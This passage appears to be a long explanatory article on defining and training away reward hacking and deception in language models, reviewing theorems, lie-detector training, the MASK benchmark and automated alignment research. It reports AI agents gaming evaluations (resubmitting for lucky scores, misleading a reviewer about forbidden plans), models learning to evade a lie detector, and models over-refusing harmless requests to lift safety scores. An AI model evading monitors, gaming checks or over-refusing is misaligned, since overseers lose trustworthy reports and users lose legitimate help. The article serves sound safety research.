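Laidlaw and colleagues meet both requirements with a *base policy*, some ordinary behaviour that exists before anyone optimises the proxy. For a self-driving car it could be an imitation of human drivers, and for the shop it could be last year's chatbot. A reward function R̃ is an *r-correlated proxy* for the true reward R if

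r = E[ (R̃ − m̃)/σ̃ × (R − m)/σ ] > 0

E is the average over the states and actions that the base policy produces, m̃ and m are the two rewards' means over the same states and actions, and σ̃ and σ are their standard deviations. The formula is the ordinary correlation coefficient. Last year's chatbot mostly made sales by finding people suitable laptops, so its sales and its customers' welfare were correlated. The negated reward has a correlation of −1 and isn't a proxy.

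*Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. The proxy is *hackable* if a policy that is optimal for it has a lower true reward than the base policy.

Both requirements rest on judgements about cases, as in the fidelity test. But the requirement of a positive correlation is also necessary for the theorem to hold.

The new definition is also closer to the old one than it looks. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies Skalse and colleagues' definition to a set of two policies, the trained one and a reference. If the trained policy earns more proxy reward than the reference, the rewards are hackable on this set exactly when it earns less true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same condition for hacking, with their base policy as the reference, and add the correlation requirement.

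### What the correlation guarantees

The theorem compares two policies by their *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure gives the share of its time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure has moved from the base policy's. It equals the average ratio of the new share to the base share, taken over what the new policy does, minus 1. If the new chatbot keeps half of what the old one did, in the same proportions, and drops the rest, every ratio is 2 and χ² is 1. If it keeps a fifth, χ² is 4.

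Let G̃ be the new policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations (σ̃), and G its gain in true reward, measured in σ. Then

G ≥ (1/r) × ( G̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²) )

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. With a divergence of 1, the square root is 0.6, so the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. With a divergence of 4, the square root is 1.2 and the bound is −0.25. The new chatbot may still be better for customers than the old one, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

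The proof standardises both rewards and writes the proxy as r times the true reward plus an error. Under the base policy, the error has mean zero and variance 1 − r². A new policy can increase its proxy reward through the error only by shifting towards states and actions where the error is large, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this increase to √((1 − r²) χ²). The rest of the proxy gain must come from the true reward.

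The new policy must do only things that the base policy sometimes does. The correlation gives no information about any other behaviour, so the proxy could be very wrong there.

To turn the theorem into a training method, Laidlaw and colleagues maximise the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ = σ̃√(1 − r²). A proxy that correlates better with the true reward therefore needs a smaller penalty. Copying the base policy makes the bound zero, so a policy that maximises the bound can't be worse than the base policy, though it may be no better. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments where some policy would improve both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. For every correlation between 0 and 1, they also construct an environment where maximising the bound leads to the best possible true reward.

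### The standard penalty

Developers already use a penalty of this kind in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They train a reward model on people's preferences between answers, then train the language model to score well on it, usually subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model. That penalty uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which grows much more slowly than chi-squared when the new policy does something the base policy would almost never do. It also compares which actions the policies choose in each state, not how often they reach that state.

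Small changes in actions can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time chooses doses close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost any penalty on actions alone fails to give a guarantee like theirs. In their counterexample, the base policy has a small probability at each step of moving from a good state to a bad state that it can't leave. The proxy wrongly gives the bad state a higher reward. If the base policy makes this move 1% of the time and a new policy makes it 2% of the time, their choices are almost identical, but the bad state's share of the time spent in the two states rises from a half to about two thirds.

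This shows that an action penalty can fail, but it doesn't show that it usually does. For a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, penalising actions and penalising occupancy are equivalent.

### Five experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments, each with a true reward that training couldn't see:

- Traffic: the proxy is the average speed of all cars, and the true reward depends on commuting time. Without a penalty, a car learns to stop on a motorway slip road, so that the traffic on the motorway flows freely and the cars behind it wait for ever.
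- Pandemic: a policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
- Glucose: a policy gives insulin to a simulated patient, and the proxy measures the cost of treatment instead of the risk to health.
- Language model: the proxy is a small reward model, and a larger one plays the part of the true reward.
- Tomatoes: a robot waters plants in a small grid, but can stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered.

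In all five environments, the proxy and true rewards were correlated under the base policy, and training without a penalty led to a true reward below the base policy's. The definition therefore classifies all five as hacking, as intended. However, the experiments include no cases where the definition shouldn't apply.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, so −47.6 beats −72.6.

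| Environment | No penalty | Base policy | KL, actions (standard) | χ², actions | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |
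| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

The results are most striking for glucose, where the standard penalty prevented a disaster but didn't improve on the base policy. The new penalty came close to the −43.4 that Laidlaw and colleagues got by training on the true reward.

For the language model, the difference between 16.94 and 16.81 is small, and the chi-squared penalty's main advantage is reliability. When another model compared the trained models' answers with the base model's, those trained with the chi-squared penalty won between 52% and 54% of the time in all five runs. With the KL penalty, the median win rate was 51.5%, but one run's was only 12%.

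### How much credit does the definition deserve?

The new method changes the standard one by penalising occupancy instead of actions, and by using chi-squared instead of KL. In the glucose simulation, switching to occupancy improved the result from −73.4 to −48.9, and switching to chi-squared added only another 1.3. In the tomato garden, chi-squared matters more, although its lead over KL on occupancy is slightly smaller than the main table suggests, because the full results include a penalty strength at which KL reached 7.32 rather than 6.86. The theorem gives no reason to expect the result in the pandemic simulation, where the best method was a KL penalty on the states visited, ignoring actions, which reached −10.24.

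RLHF developers had been keeping models close to a base policy for years without a new definition of reward hacking. Using chi-squared didn't require one either, since Huang and colleagues had already proposed it for language models in 2024, on other theoretical grounds, as Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers had also penalised differences in occupancy before, to train systems that imitate experts, but Laidlaw and colleagues believe they were the first to study such penalties as a remedy for reward hacking.

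The definition did provide a reason to combine these pieces. Because it describes the proxy's error by its correlation over states and actions, the proof can use only the error's variance, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives a bound with the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures. If the definition had instead required large errors to be exponentially rare under the base policy, a standard inequality would have given a bound with the KL divergence.

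Another rival definition, which Laidlaw and colleagues reject, says that a good proxy never differs from the true reward by more than some constant c. In the worst case, every policy's true reward is then its proxy reward minus c, so the safest policy is the one with the highest proxy reward. Training under this definition would therefore maximize proxy reward without a penalty, which in the glucose simulation would have led to a result of −599.0. The correlation-based definition clearly leads to a better training method. But this rival is weak, and Laidlaw and colleagues had noticed that real proxies can differ from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts.

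The theorem and the training method depend on the correlation in the definition. Calling a fall below the base policy "hacking" only names the case where G is negative. Someone who preferred a different threshold could keep both the theorem and the training method unchanged.

The experiments also set the penalty differently from the theory. In the theorem, λ depends on the correlation, but Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of values and reported the one with the highest true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't do this. In the glucose simulation, four of the seven strengths they tried for the new penalty did worse than the base policy. The strongest was one of the four, scoring −113.3, even though it was stronger than the theorem requires for any correlation. This shouldn't have happened if training had maximised the penalised reward exactly. Part of the reason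 may be errors in the divergence estimates, which come from a separate network during training.

### Hacking that the definition misses

Suppose last year's chatbot left 60 out of every 100 customers with a suitable laptop. After training on sales, the new chatbot asks better questions, which alone would raise the number to 75, but it also misleads customers about batteries, which lowers it to 70. Its true reward is still higher than the base policy's, so by this definition it isn't hacking, even though the shop would want to know that it misleads customers.

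Whether a behaviour counts as hacking also depends on the choice of base policy. If the base policy were a chatbot that satisfied 75 customers, the same behaviour would count as hacking. For the tomato garden, Laidlaw and colleagues made the base policy by training a robot on the true reward and adding random actions 10% of the time, to leave room for improvement. With fewer random actions, the threshold for hacking would have been higher.

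The definition doesn't provide a detector, because applying it requires measuring the trained policy's true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues could do this because they had written or chosen the true rewards themselves. A shop that could measure its customers' welfare in every conversation would have little need for a proxy reward.

The theorem is a partial substitute, because its bound requires only the correlation, the proxy gain and the divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's mean squared error is at most 20% of the true reward's variance, measured on the base policy's behaviour, the correlation is at least 0.8. The shop could have people assess a sample of last year's conversations, then use their assessments to estimate the correlation and calculate the bound for the new chatbot. A positive bound would show that the new chatbot is better than the old one, as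 far as the estimates can be trusted, but a negative bound would not show which is better.

### Training against the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use the same definition of a proxy to derive another training method. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, and train the system to do as well as possible on whichever is worst for it. With the true reward in standardised form, they prove that

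G ≥ r G̃ − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G̃²)

In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, Liu and colleagues' bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.8 instead of 0.5. With a divergence of 4, the bound is about −0.24 instead of −0.25. Algebra shows that the new bound is never weaker than the old one and that, for any positive proxy gain, the two are positive in exactly the same cases. The new bound can therefore guarantee larger improvements, but it can't rule out hacking in any case where the earlier theorem couldn't.

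Liu and colleagues also found that the earlier method's policies sometimes did things that the base policy never did, a case neither theorem covers. They attribute this to too little training of the network that estimates the divergence. Training that network more greatly reduced such behaviour and improved the earlier method's worst-case results.

In tests on the same five environments, the new method had better worst-case results than the earlier one and was competitive on the true reward. However, the worst-case comparison favours the new method because it scores policies on the quantity that the new method maximises. The scores also leave out any run in which a policy did something the base policy never did, though Liu and colleagues report separately how often this happened.

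A fairer comparison used 1,000 randomly chosen rewards at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic simulations. Each reward was a weighted sum of features such as speed and commuting time. The new method had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. Liu and colleagues also chose r by the worst-case result, which doesn't require knowing the true reward. However, they say there is no principled way to find the best value.

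A variant of their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the designer already knows. This variant performed best under the worst-case reward that fits the assumption, and the designer can use it to see which weights would do the most damage. Its performance declined when the test rewards included features missing from training, while the version without the assumption declined very little.

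## What does a successful training intervention show?

Laidlaw and colleagues knew the true reward in each of their experiments, but researchers who want to make a model less deceptive have no such number to check their results against. They choose a definition of deception, build a measure from it, train the model to do better on it, and report that measured deception fell. This result does not by itself show that the definition was a good one, because measured deception can fall for reasons that have little to do with the definition.

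### Why a measured behaviour might fall

Suppose the laptop shop adopts the belief-based definition. Its staff read a sample of conversations, mark the replies that left a customer with a false belief, and train the chatbot to avoid replies like those. In tests, the share of its replies that are deceptive by this definition falls from 30% before training to 5% after.

The chatbot may have learned only what the test looks like. If every test conversation opens with a question about a battery, it could learn to quote the battery results and go on misleading customers about screens. To rule this out, the shop needs a held-out test that differs in form as well as content, such as a complaint from someone who has already bought a laptop, rather than new questions written to the old template.

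The chatbot may instead have learned to mislead customers in ways that the staff don't notice. A held-out test won't reveal this if the same staff mark it. The shop needs a measure that wasn't used in training and doesn't share the staff's blind spots. For example, it could ask customers what they now believe about the laptop and compare their answers with the test results.

Training may also have changed the chatbot in some broad way that reduces deception under any definition. A chatbot that answers every question with "please ask a member of staff" misleads nobody and will do well on any held-out test of honesty. Checking that the chatbot is still helpful rules out this case, but a milder change, such as general caution, could leave it helpful and still have nothing to do with the definition. The intervention test controls for this by training another copy on a rival definition. If penalising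 plain falsehoods also brings the rate down to 5%, the shop has no reason to prefer the belief-based definition.

### Training against a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied when training leads to honesty and when to concealment. They imagine a developer with cheap labellers, who can't spot deception and tend to prefer deceptive answers, and expensive labellers, who spot it and prefer the truth. To save money, the developer trains a lie detector on a few expensive labels and sends an answer to the expensive labellers only if the detector flags it.

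Cundy and Gleave call a response deceptive if something earlier in the conversation directly contradicts it. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has. They trained a probe on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. The reward was highest for a lie that the probe missed (2), lower for a truthful answer (1) and lowest for a lie that the probe caught (−1).

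They then trained Llama models, mostly one with 8 billion parameters, using two algorithms. DPO learns from the fixed pairs of answers. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from their rewards, so it can explore. Cundy and Gleave had GPT-4o, which had no part in the training, judge whether the trained models' answers to new questions were deceptive. GPT-4o agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

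When the probe caught 95% of lies, GRPO produced a model that lied in 8% of its answers. When the probe caught 57%, the model lied in 93% of its answers, and the probe missed almost all of these lies. The change was abrupt, with more than 85% of answers deceptive once the catch rate fell below roughly 70% to 75%. DPO kept deception under 25% with any realistic probe. With a catch rate of about 70%, a strong KL penalty for moving away from the starting model brought GRPO's deception rate close to zero, and a weak one let it rise to about 90%.

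All of these runs used the same definition and examples. A researcher who tried only GRPO with a weak probe would have seen a failure, but that would have been no reason to reject the definition. If they had scored that run with the probe used in training, they would have wrongly reported a success.

The good outcomes aren't strong evidence for the definition either, since the models stayed honest partly because the training was too weak to make them dishonest. They started out fairly honest, and Cundy and Gleave attribute part of their final honesty to the KL penalty, which kept them from changing much. Cundy and Gleave also suggest that models trained with DPO did well because they were largely unable to learn how to fool the probe.

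For developers who want to train with lie detectors anyway, Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, an algorithm that explores less, a strong penalty, and additional monitors that aren't used for labelling. In their own experiment, they used GPT-4o as an independent check of this kind. Their control for format was weaker, because the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions. They didn't compare definitions, and their own definition would not cover the laptop chatbot, because nothing in the conversation contradicts its claim that no customer has returned the laptop.

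### How MASK turns deception into a contradiction

Cundy and Gleave put the relevant facts in the prompt, so they didn't have to work out what the model believed. To study lies about general knowledge, researchers need a way to establish the model's beliefs. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define lying in *The MASK Benchmark* as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent of getting someone to accept the statement. They then express the difference between statement and belief in a form that a program can check.

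Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a proposition, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and includes a *pressure prompt* that gives the model a reason to say something false about it. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes six types of pressure prompt. Some put the model in a situation that rewards lying about a well-known fact or a fact given in its instructions. Others ask it to stand by an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or write disinformation.

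In separate conversations without any pressure, the model answers the question three times, plus two indirect questions if the proposition has a yes-or-no answer. If its answers agree, they count as its belief. This step is unnecessary for facts given in the instructions. Another language model identifies the answer each response commits to, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief. If they differ, the model has lied.

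By this measure, a model that states a false belief it sincerely holds is honest. Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to lie more under pressure (−0.60 between computing power and honesty). A developer who measured only factual accuracy would have wrongly concluded that these models were more honest.

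The procedure doesn't check for intent, though, which is part of the definition. Ren and colleagues instead tried to build intent into the examples by choosing situations, such as writing a press statement, where a falsehood could plausibly mislead someone. The procedure also counts only explicit falsehoods as lies, so a model that dodged every question would get a perfect honesty score, and the laptop chatbot would also score well.

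Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated verdicts 86.4% of the time. They also took GPT-4o out of its role after each answer and asked whether the answer had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest. These figures suggest that MASK measures roughly what it is supposed to, but the lying rate can still fall for reasons that don't involve MASK's definition. Instructing Llama-2-7B to be honest and truthful, without telling it what counts as a lie, raised its honesty score by about 12 points.

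### Ten failures, each specified by benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which Anthropic published in August 2026, reports a much larger set of interventions. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. For each behaviour, the agents got a written description and three to five public benchmark scores to improve. For deception, the scores came from three parts of MASK.

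Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They started from a survey of earlier research, which other agents had compiled, and shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard. An agent would propose a method, train the model for about half an hour on one GPU, get its scores, and try again. The score on each benchmark is the share of the gap to perfection that training closes:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

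A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combine the benchmarks by taking the geometric mean of these shares, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. Shares of 90%, 90% and 10% have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%, and if any benchmark doesn't improve, the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore can't make up for neglecting one benchmark by excelling at the others.

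The table shows the best result for each failure on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve, and how the held-out benchmark differed from them.

| Failure | Behaviour that counts | Gap closed | New in the held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for what the user wants | 96% | Choices in text adventures |
| Deception | Stating what it privately knows to be false, under pressure | 82% | Other incentives to deceive |
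| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data it processes | 79% | Tasks that involve using tools |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67% | An unseen type of disguise |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group drive what it writes | 60% | Scenes with two people, new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | Cases under European privacy law |
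| Power seeking | Covert or harmful acts for needless advantage | 41% | Unseen games from the same benchmark |
| Hallucination | Making claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's belief instead of the truth | 26% | Repeated pushback from the user |

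The agents knew the names of the benchmarks they were optimising for but never saw the test questions, and the held-out data was stored in an account they couldn't read. They weren't allowed to use benchmark data or any text from a larger model, and a monitoring model read their code before each training run. They also had to describe each method in writing before seeing its results, so they couldn't invent a rationale afterwards.

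On all ten failures, the leaderboard's top method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. This is good evidence that the models hadn't just learned the format of the tests, though it is stronger for some failures than for others. The benchmark tested prompt injection with a new kind of task, but it tested power-seeking only with new games from a familiar set.

Chen and colleagues then tested the leading method with the best held-out score on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, where the gains persisted. They also tested it with Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents scenarios and talks to the target over several turns, and a judge scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Trained models did better than untrained ones on almost every failure and length of conversation. They hadn't used Petri to choose the methods, so this was a cleaner test than the held-out benchmarks.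 But they had told the auditor to elicit the same behaviour that the benchmarks measure, so the test can show that a method works in only one format, but not that the behaviour is poorly defined.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent was optimising Petri's score, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

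### The human researchers and the cheating agents

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had each worked on AI safety for at least a year and written about one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap on deception over several runs, and the human ideas closed an average of 20%.

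Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't see their results and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so it is somewhat too high. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. The 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as the 30 that didn't, and this may be the more informative comparison.

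After the runs, another monitor read the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Ten involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and eight involved misleading the reviewer about a forbidden plan, with some overlap between the categories. One lucky resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the methods that Chen and colleagues report was flagged. The count depends on how well the monitor detects cheating. Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to evade it, and that more determined ones might.

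### When one benchmark defines the failure

Chen and colleagues tested whether the variety of benchmarks mattered by having one team optimise a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, Chen and colleagues report changes of 2.0% and −11.9%, so the trained model did worse than the untrained one on the second.

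They repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, giving each of three teams a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. When they tested each team's winning model on three scores that the team hadn't optimised, one rose, two fell, and the average barely moved. (One of the three is the share of harmless requests that the model still answers, so the average mixes safety with helpfulness. But two scores fell, so at least one of the unseen jailbreak benchmarks must have got worse.)

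Each benchmark in effect defines a jailbreak in its own way, as a response to certain harmful requests, in certain disguises, that a certain grader counts as real help. All three teams were working on "jailbreaks" in the same general sense, yet optimising for one benchmark's definition brought little improvement on the others. In the main study, the agents had to improve on several kinds of disguise at once, and the gains carried over to a benchmark they had never seen. This suggests that the problem was how narrow each benchmark was, not the general idea of a jailbreak. However, a larger set of benchmarks also contains more test questions, which makes lucky scores rarer, so breadth may not be the only reason the gains carried over.

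Models could also score higher on two of the single benchmarks by refusing requests. For the HarmBench team, methods rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80% of the gap, while the accepted ones closed 29%. For StrongREJECT, the figures were 95% and 43%. Some rejected models answered as few as 6% of harmless requests. Without a separate check on refusals, the team would have picked a model that hardly answers anything, and its score would have seemed to strongly support the benchmark's definition.

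Several benchmarks together are still only a proxy. For deception, Chen and colleagues ran Petri audits on four methods from different parts of the leaderboard. The untrained model scored 7.5, where lower is safer. The method near the bottom had a slightly positive benchmark score but made the model worse in the audit, raising its score to 8.1. The method near the middle scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, so the winner's higher benchmark score brought no further gain in the audit. Audit results for prompt injection levelled off similarly. Chen and colleagues tested four methods for each of the two failures, and they treat this as an open question.

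### A passed check that hid a cost

Each method also had to pass a check on general abilities, which covered knowledge questions, school mathematics, and IFEval, a test of whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify. A method failed if, on any of these, the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the untrained model's. All ten winning methods passed. In its summary, Anthropic says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities".

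But the instruction-following score fell on all ten. On prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination, it fell by between 9.5 and 12 points. IFEval had only 200 prompts, so the check would generally miss a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues explain in an appendix that the check can rule out a collapse but can't certify that abilities are unchanged. (The model trained against reward hacking also lost 10 points in mathematics.)

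Any one of these drops could be noise. If training had no effect on instruction-following, and each result were an independent coin toss, all ten would fall about once in a thousand tries. The results aren't fully independent, because they share five starting models and the same 200 prompts, but a real decline is a much more likely explanation than chance. The check missed this pattern because it tested each result separately.

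The drop in scores also raises doubts about what the models learned. The agent warned, in the write-up of its best deception method, that a model trained to ignore pressure in a prompt may learn to ignore anything added to the prompt, including legitimate instructions. It included training examples to prevent this, yet the deception model's score was among the five that fell most. A model that pays less attention to its prompt would probably lie less under pressure, and would also be harder to jailbreak or hijack with hidden instructions. If the training had this effect, some of the improvement on three differently defined failures came from the same broad change. Chen and colleagues don't test this possibility.

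Refusing more did have a broad effect. In another experiment, agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model against ten failures at once. The submission with the highest safety score failed the checks because it refused too many harmless requests. It beat the best accepted submission on nine of the ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and self-harm. A model that refuses more improves under almost any definition of almost any failure, so improvement alone can't show that a particular definition was well chosen.

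### What the definitions contributed

The deception run provides the strongest sign that a definition helped. Under MASK, a lie is a contradiction between what a model says neutrally and what it says under pressure, so an obvious remedy is to train the model to answer the same way under pressure as it does neutrally. The best human idea and the agents' best method both did this, using the model's own neutral answers as the target. Defining deception as saying something untrue would have suggested teaching the model more facts, which wouldn't stop it from contradicting them. The agents' method also paired true and false statements in otherwise identical prompts, so that the model couldn't succeed by contradicting whatever it was given.

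This remedy isn't specific to deception, though. The human proposal cites earlier work that used the same kind of training to reduce sycophancy in the same model. A researcher who started from a definition of sycophancy might have arrived at much the same method. Nobody has checked whether the resulting model would have lied more than this one.

The size of an improvement also depends on the training methods available. When Chen and colleagues restricted the agents to imitating example answers, the agents closed only 4.5% of the sycophancy gap. Allowing one additional training objective raised this to 18.7%, and lifting all the restrictions raised it to 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the definition and benchmarks were the same throughout. Sycophancy's low position in the table therefore does not show that its definition is worse than the definition of reward hacking. The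 reward-hacking benchmarks involve no base policy or correlation, so the 96% is not evidence for or against the definitions of Skalse and Laidlaw.

Chen and colleagues chose the benchmarks and gave the agents each definition in a briefing. The agents searched for better training methods, not better definitions, and no run compared rival definitions of the same failure under the same conditions. An easy first step would be to score each of the ten trained models on the benchmarks for the other nine failures. If the model trained against prompt injection lied about as rarely as the one trained on MASK, the definition of deception would deserve little credit for the 82%.

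## Can AI agents check usefulness more reliably than agreement with intuitions?

Chen and colleagues' agents searched for better training methods, while people supplied the definitions. Agents could also propose definitions, probably more than any team of researchers would have time to read, so the researchers would need a way to pick out the good ones. Agents could put each proposal through the detector, theorem and intervention tests, or judge how well it fits what people mean by the word. In either case, an agent may report a wrong answer as confidently as a right one, so the reliability of the results depends largely on whether anybody can check its work.

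### Why experiments and proofs are easier to check

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argued in 2025 that some parts of alignment research will be easier to automate than others, and he sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some fields, progress means raising a number, such as a score for how well a model predicts text. In ordinary science, researchers also have to interpret experiments and choose new ones, but they can test an interpretation by its predictions and check mathematics step by step. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and speculation about the distant future, experiments and proofs help little, so people can only think and argue. He thinks people have a fairly strong record of evaluating ordinary science but a weak record with conceptual research, because disagreements there are widespread and hard to resolve.

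Good evaluation helps with automation because developers can train an agent on it, or at least use it to notice and correct the agent's failures. With poor evaluation, the agent may learn to flatter or cheat, or nobody may be able to judge its work. Carlsmith expects experimental alignment research to be about as hard to evaluate as physics or biology, where companies have commercial reasons to solve the evaluation problem. He would then use automated experimenters to find out how far to trust AI with conceptual alignment research.

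Carlsmith's examples of conceptual alignment research include formalising the field's concepts more clearly. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question conceptual if nobody has a true answer to compare with or an accepted method for finding one, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. One of their examples is whether a formalisation faithfully represents an intuitive concept, which is nearly the same as Carlsmith's example and very close to the question behind the fidelity test.

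But Carlsmith classifies research by the tools available for checking it, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, yet it isn't conceptual research in this sense, because physicists could check its predictions and its mathematics. By the same reasoning, part of the work of choosing a definition is no longer conceptual research when researchers can apply the three tests of usefulness. However an agent arrives at a definition of deception, researchers can train a probe on the resulting labels and measure how well it detects deception in conversations about loans.

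### What an agent leaves out

One commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that ordinary science also relies heavily on conceptual thinking. When the commenter looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. According to the commenter, the shorter figure came from experimenters who timed how fast a chemical cleared from the gap between two neurons and assumed it was being reabsorbed, when most of it had drifted away. Repeating the experiments would have produced the same two figures, so to resolve the conflict, somebody had to suspect that one experiment wasn't measuring what the experimenters thought.

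Carlsmith replied that once an AI suggests an explanation like this, researchers can plausibly test it. The commenter answered that researchers can usually check an insight that an agent offers, but can't check its report that nothing is missing. The commenter had already seen language models fail to mention a basic confusion in an idea put to them.

Someone else in the discussion suggested settling for an agent that misses only a few more considerations than human researchers do. Another point raised was that the problem isn't unique to alignment, at least if the agent isn't deliberately withholding ideas. A company that asks an agent for a more efficient neural network can measure the efficiency of the proposed network, but can't tell whether the agent overlooked a better one. The commenter roughly accepted this.

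Part of this limit is familiar, since people and agents alike can compare only the definitions that somebody has thought of. The more worrying problem is that an agent might run every experiment correctly and never mention that one of them measured the wrong thing, as the timing of the brain chemicals did.

### Crisp tasks with fuzzy parts

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that omissions and misjudgements of this kind could convince researchers that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. They use the alignment researcher Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A *crisp task*, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, so experts reliably agree on the right answer. A *fuzzy task* lacks such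 criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few people could write down the rule they use. But Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely believed without good evidence that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments corrected them. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes this way, because a deployed misaligned system could do great harm before anyone discovers the problem.

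The detector test ends in a score, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that even tasks that look crisp contain many judgement calls. An agent that looks for bad behaviour in a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret what the model did, and how to present the results. Researchers can't safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves, so they measure proxies, such as honesty tests and probes, and then have to make the larger judgement of how relevant the results are to the behaviour they care about.

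Training agents to please reviewers makes the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose the laptop shop hires reviewers who catch nine in ten coding mistakes but only one in ten badly chosen outcomes, and an agent makes 50 errors of each kind. After review, 5 coding mistakes and 45 badly chosen outcomes remain. If the shop trains the agent on the reviewers' approval, the agent will learn to avoid coding mistakes, but the training will barely discourage it from choosing bad outcomes. It may learn to choose bad outcomes that are easy to do well on and sound convincing.

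Bowkis and colleagues also warn that agents make mistakes a reviewer wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the purpose of the test to the model taking it. Agents built from the same model also tend to share errors. If ten agents report that a definition passed the detector test, but all used the same model to label the transcripts, one misreading of the definition could spoil all ten reports. The paper expects agents eventually to invent the measures that other agents optimise, in which case a flaw in one measure would spread to all the work that relies on it. A flawed definition could spread in the same way.

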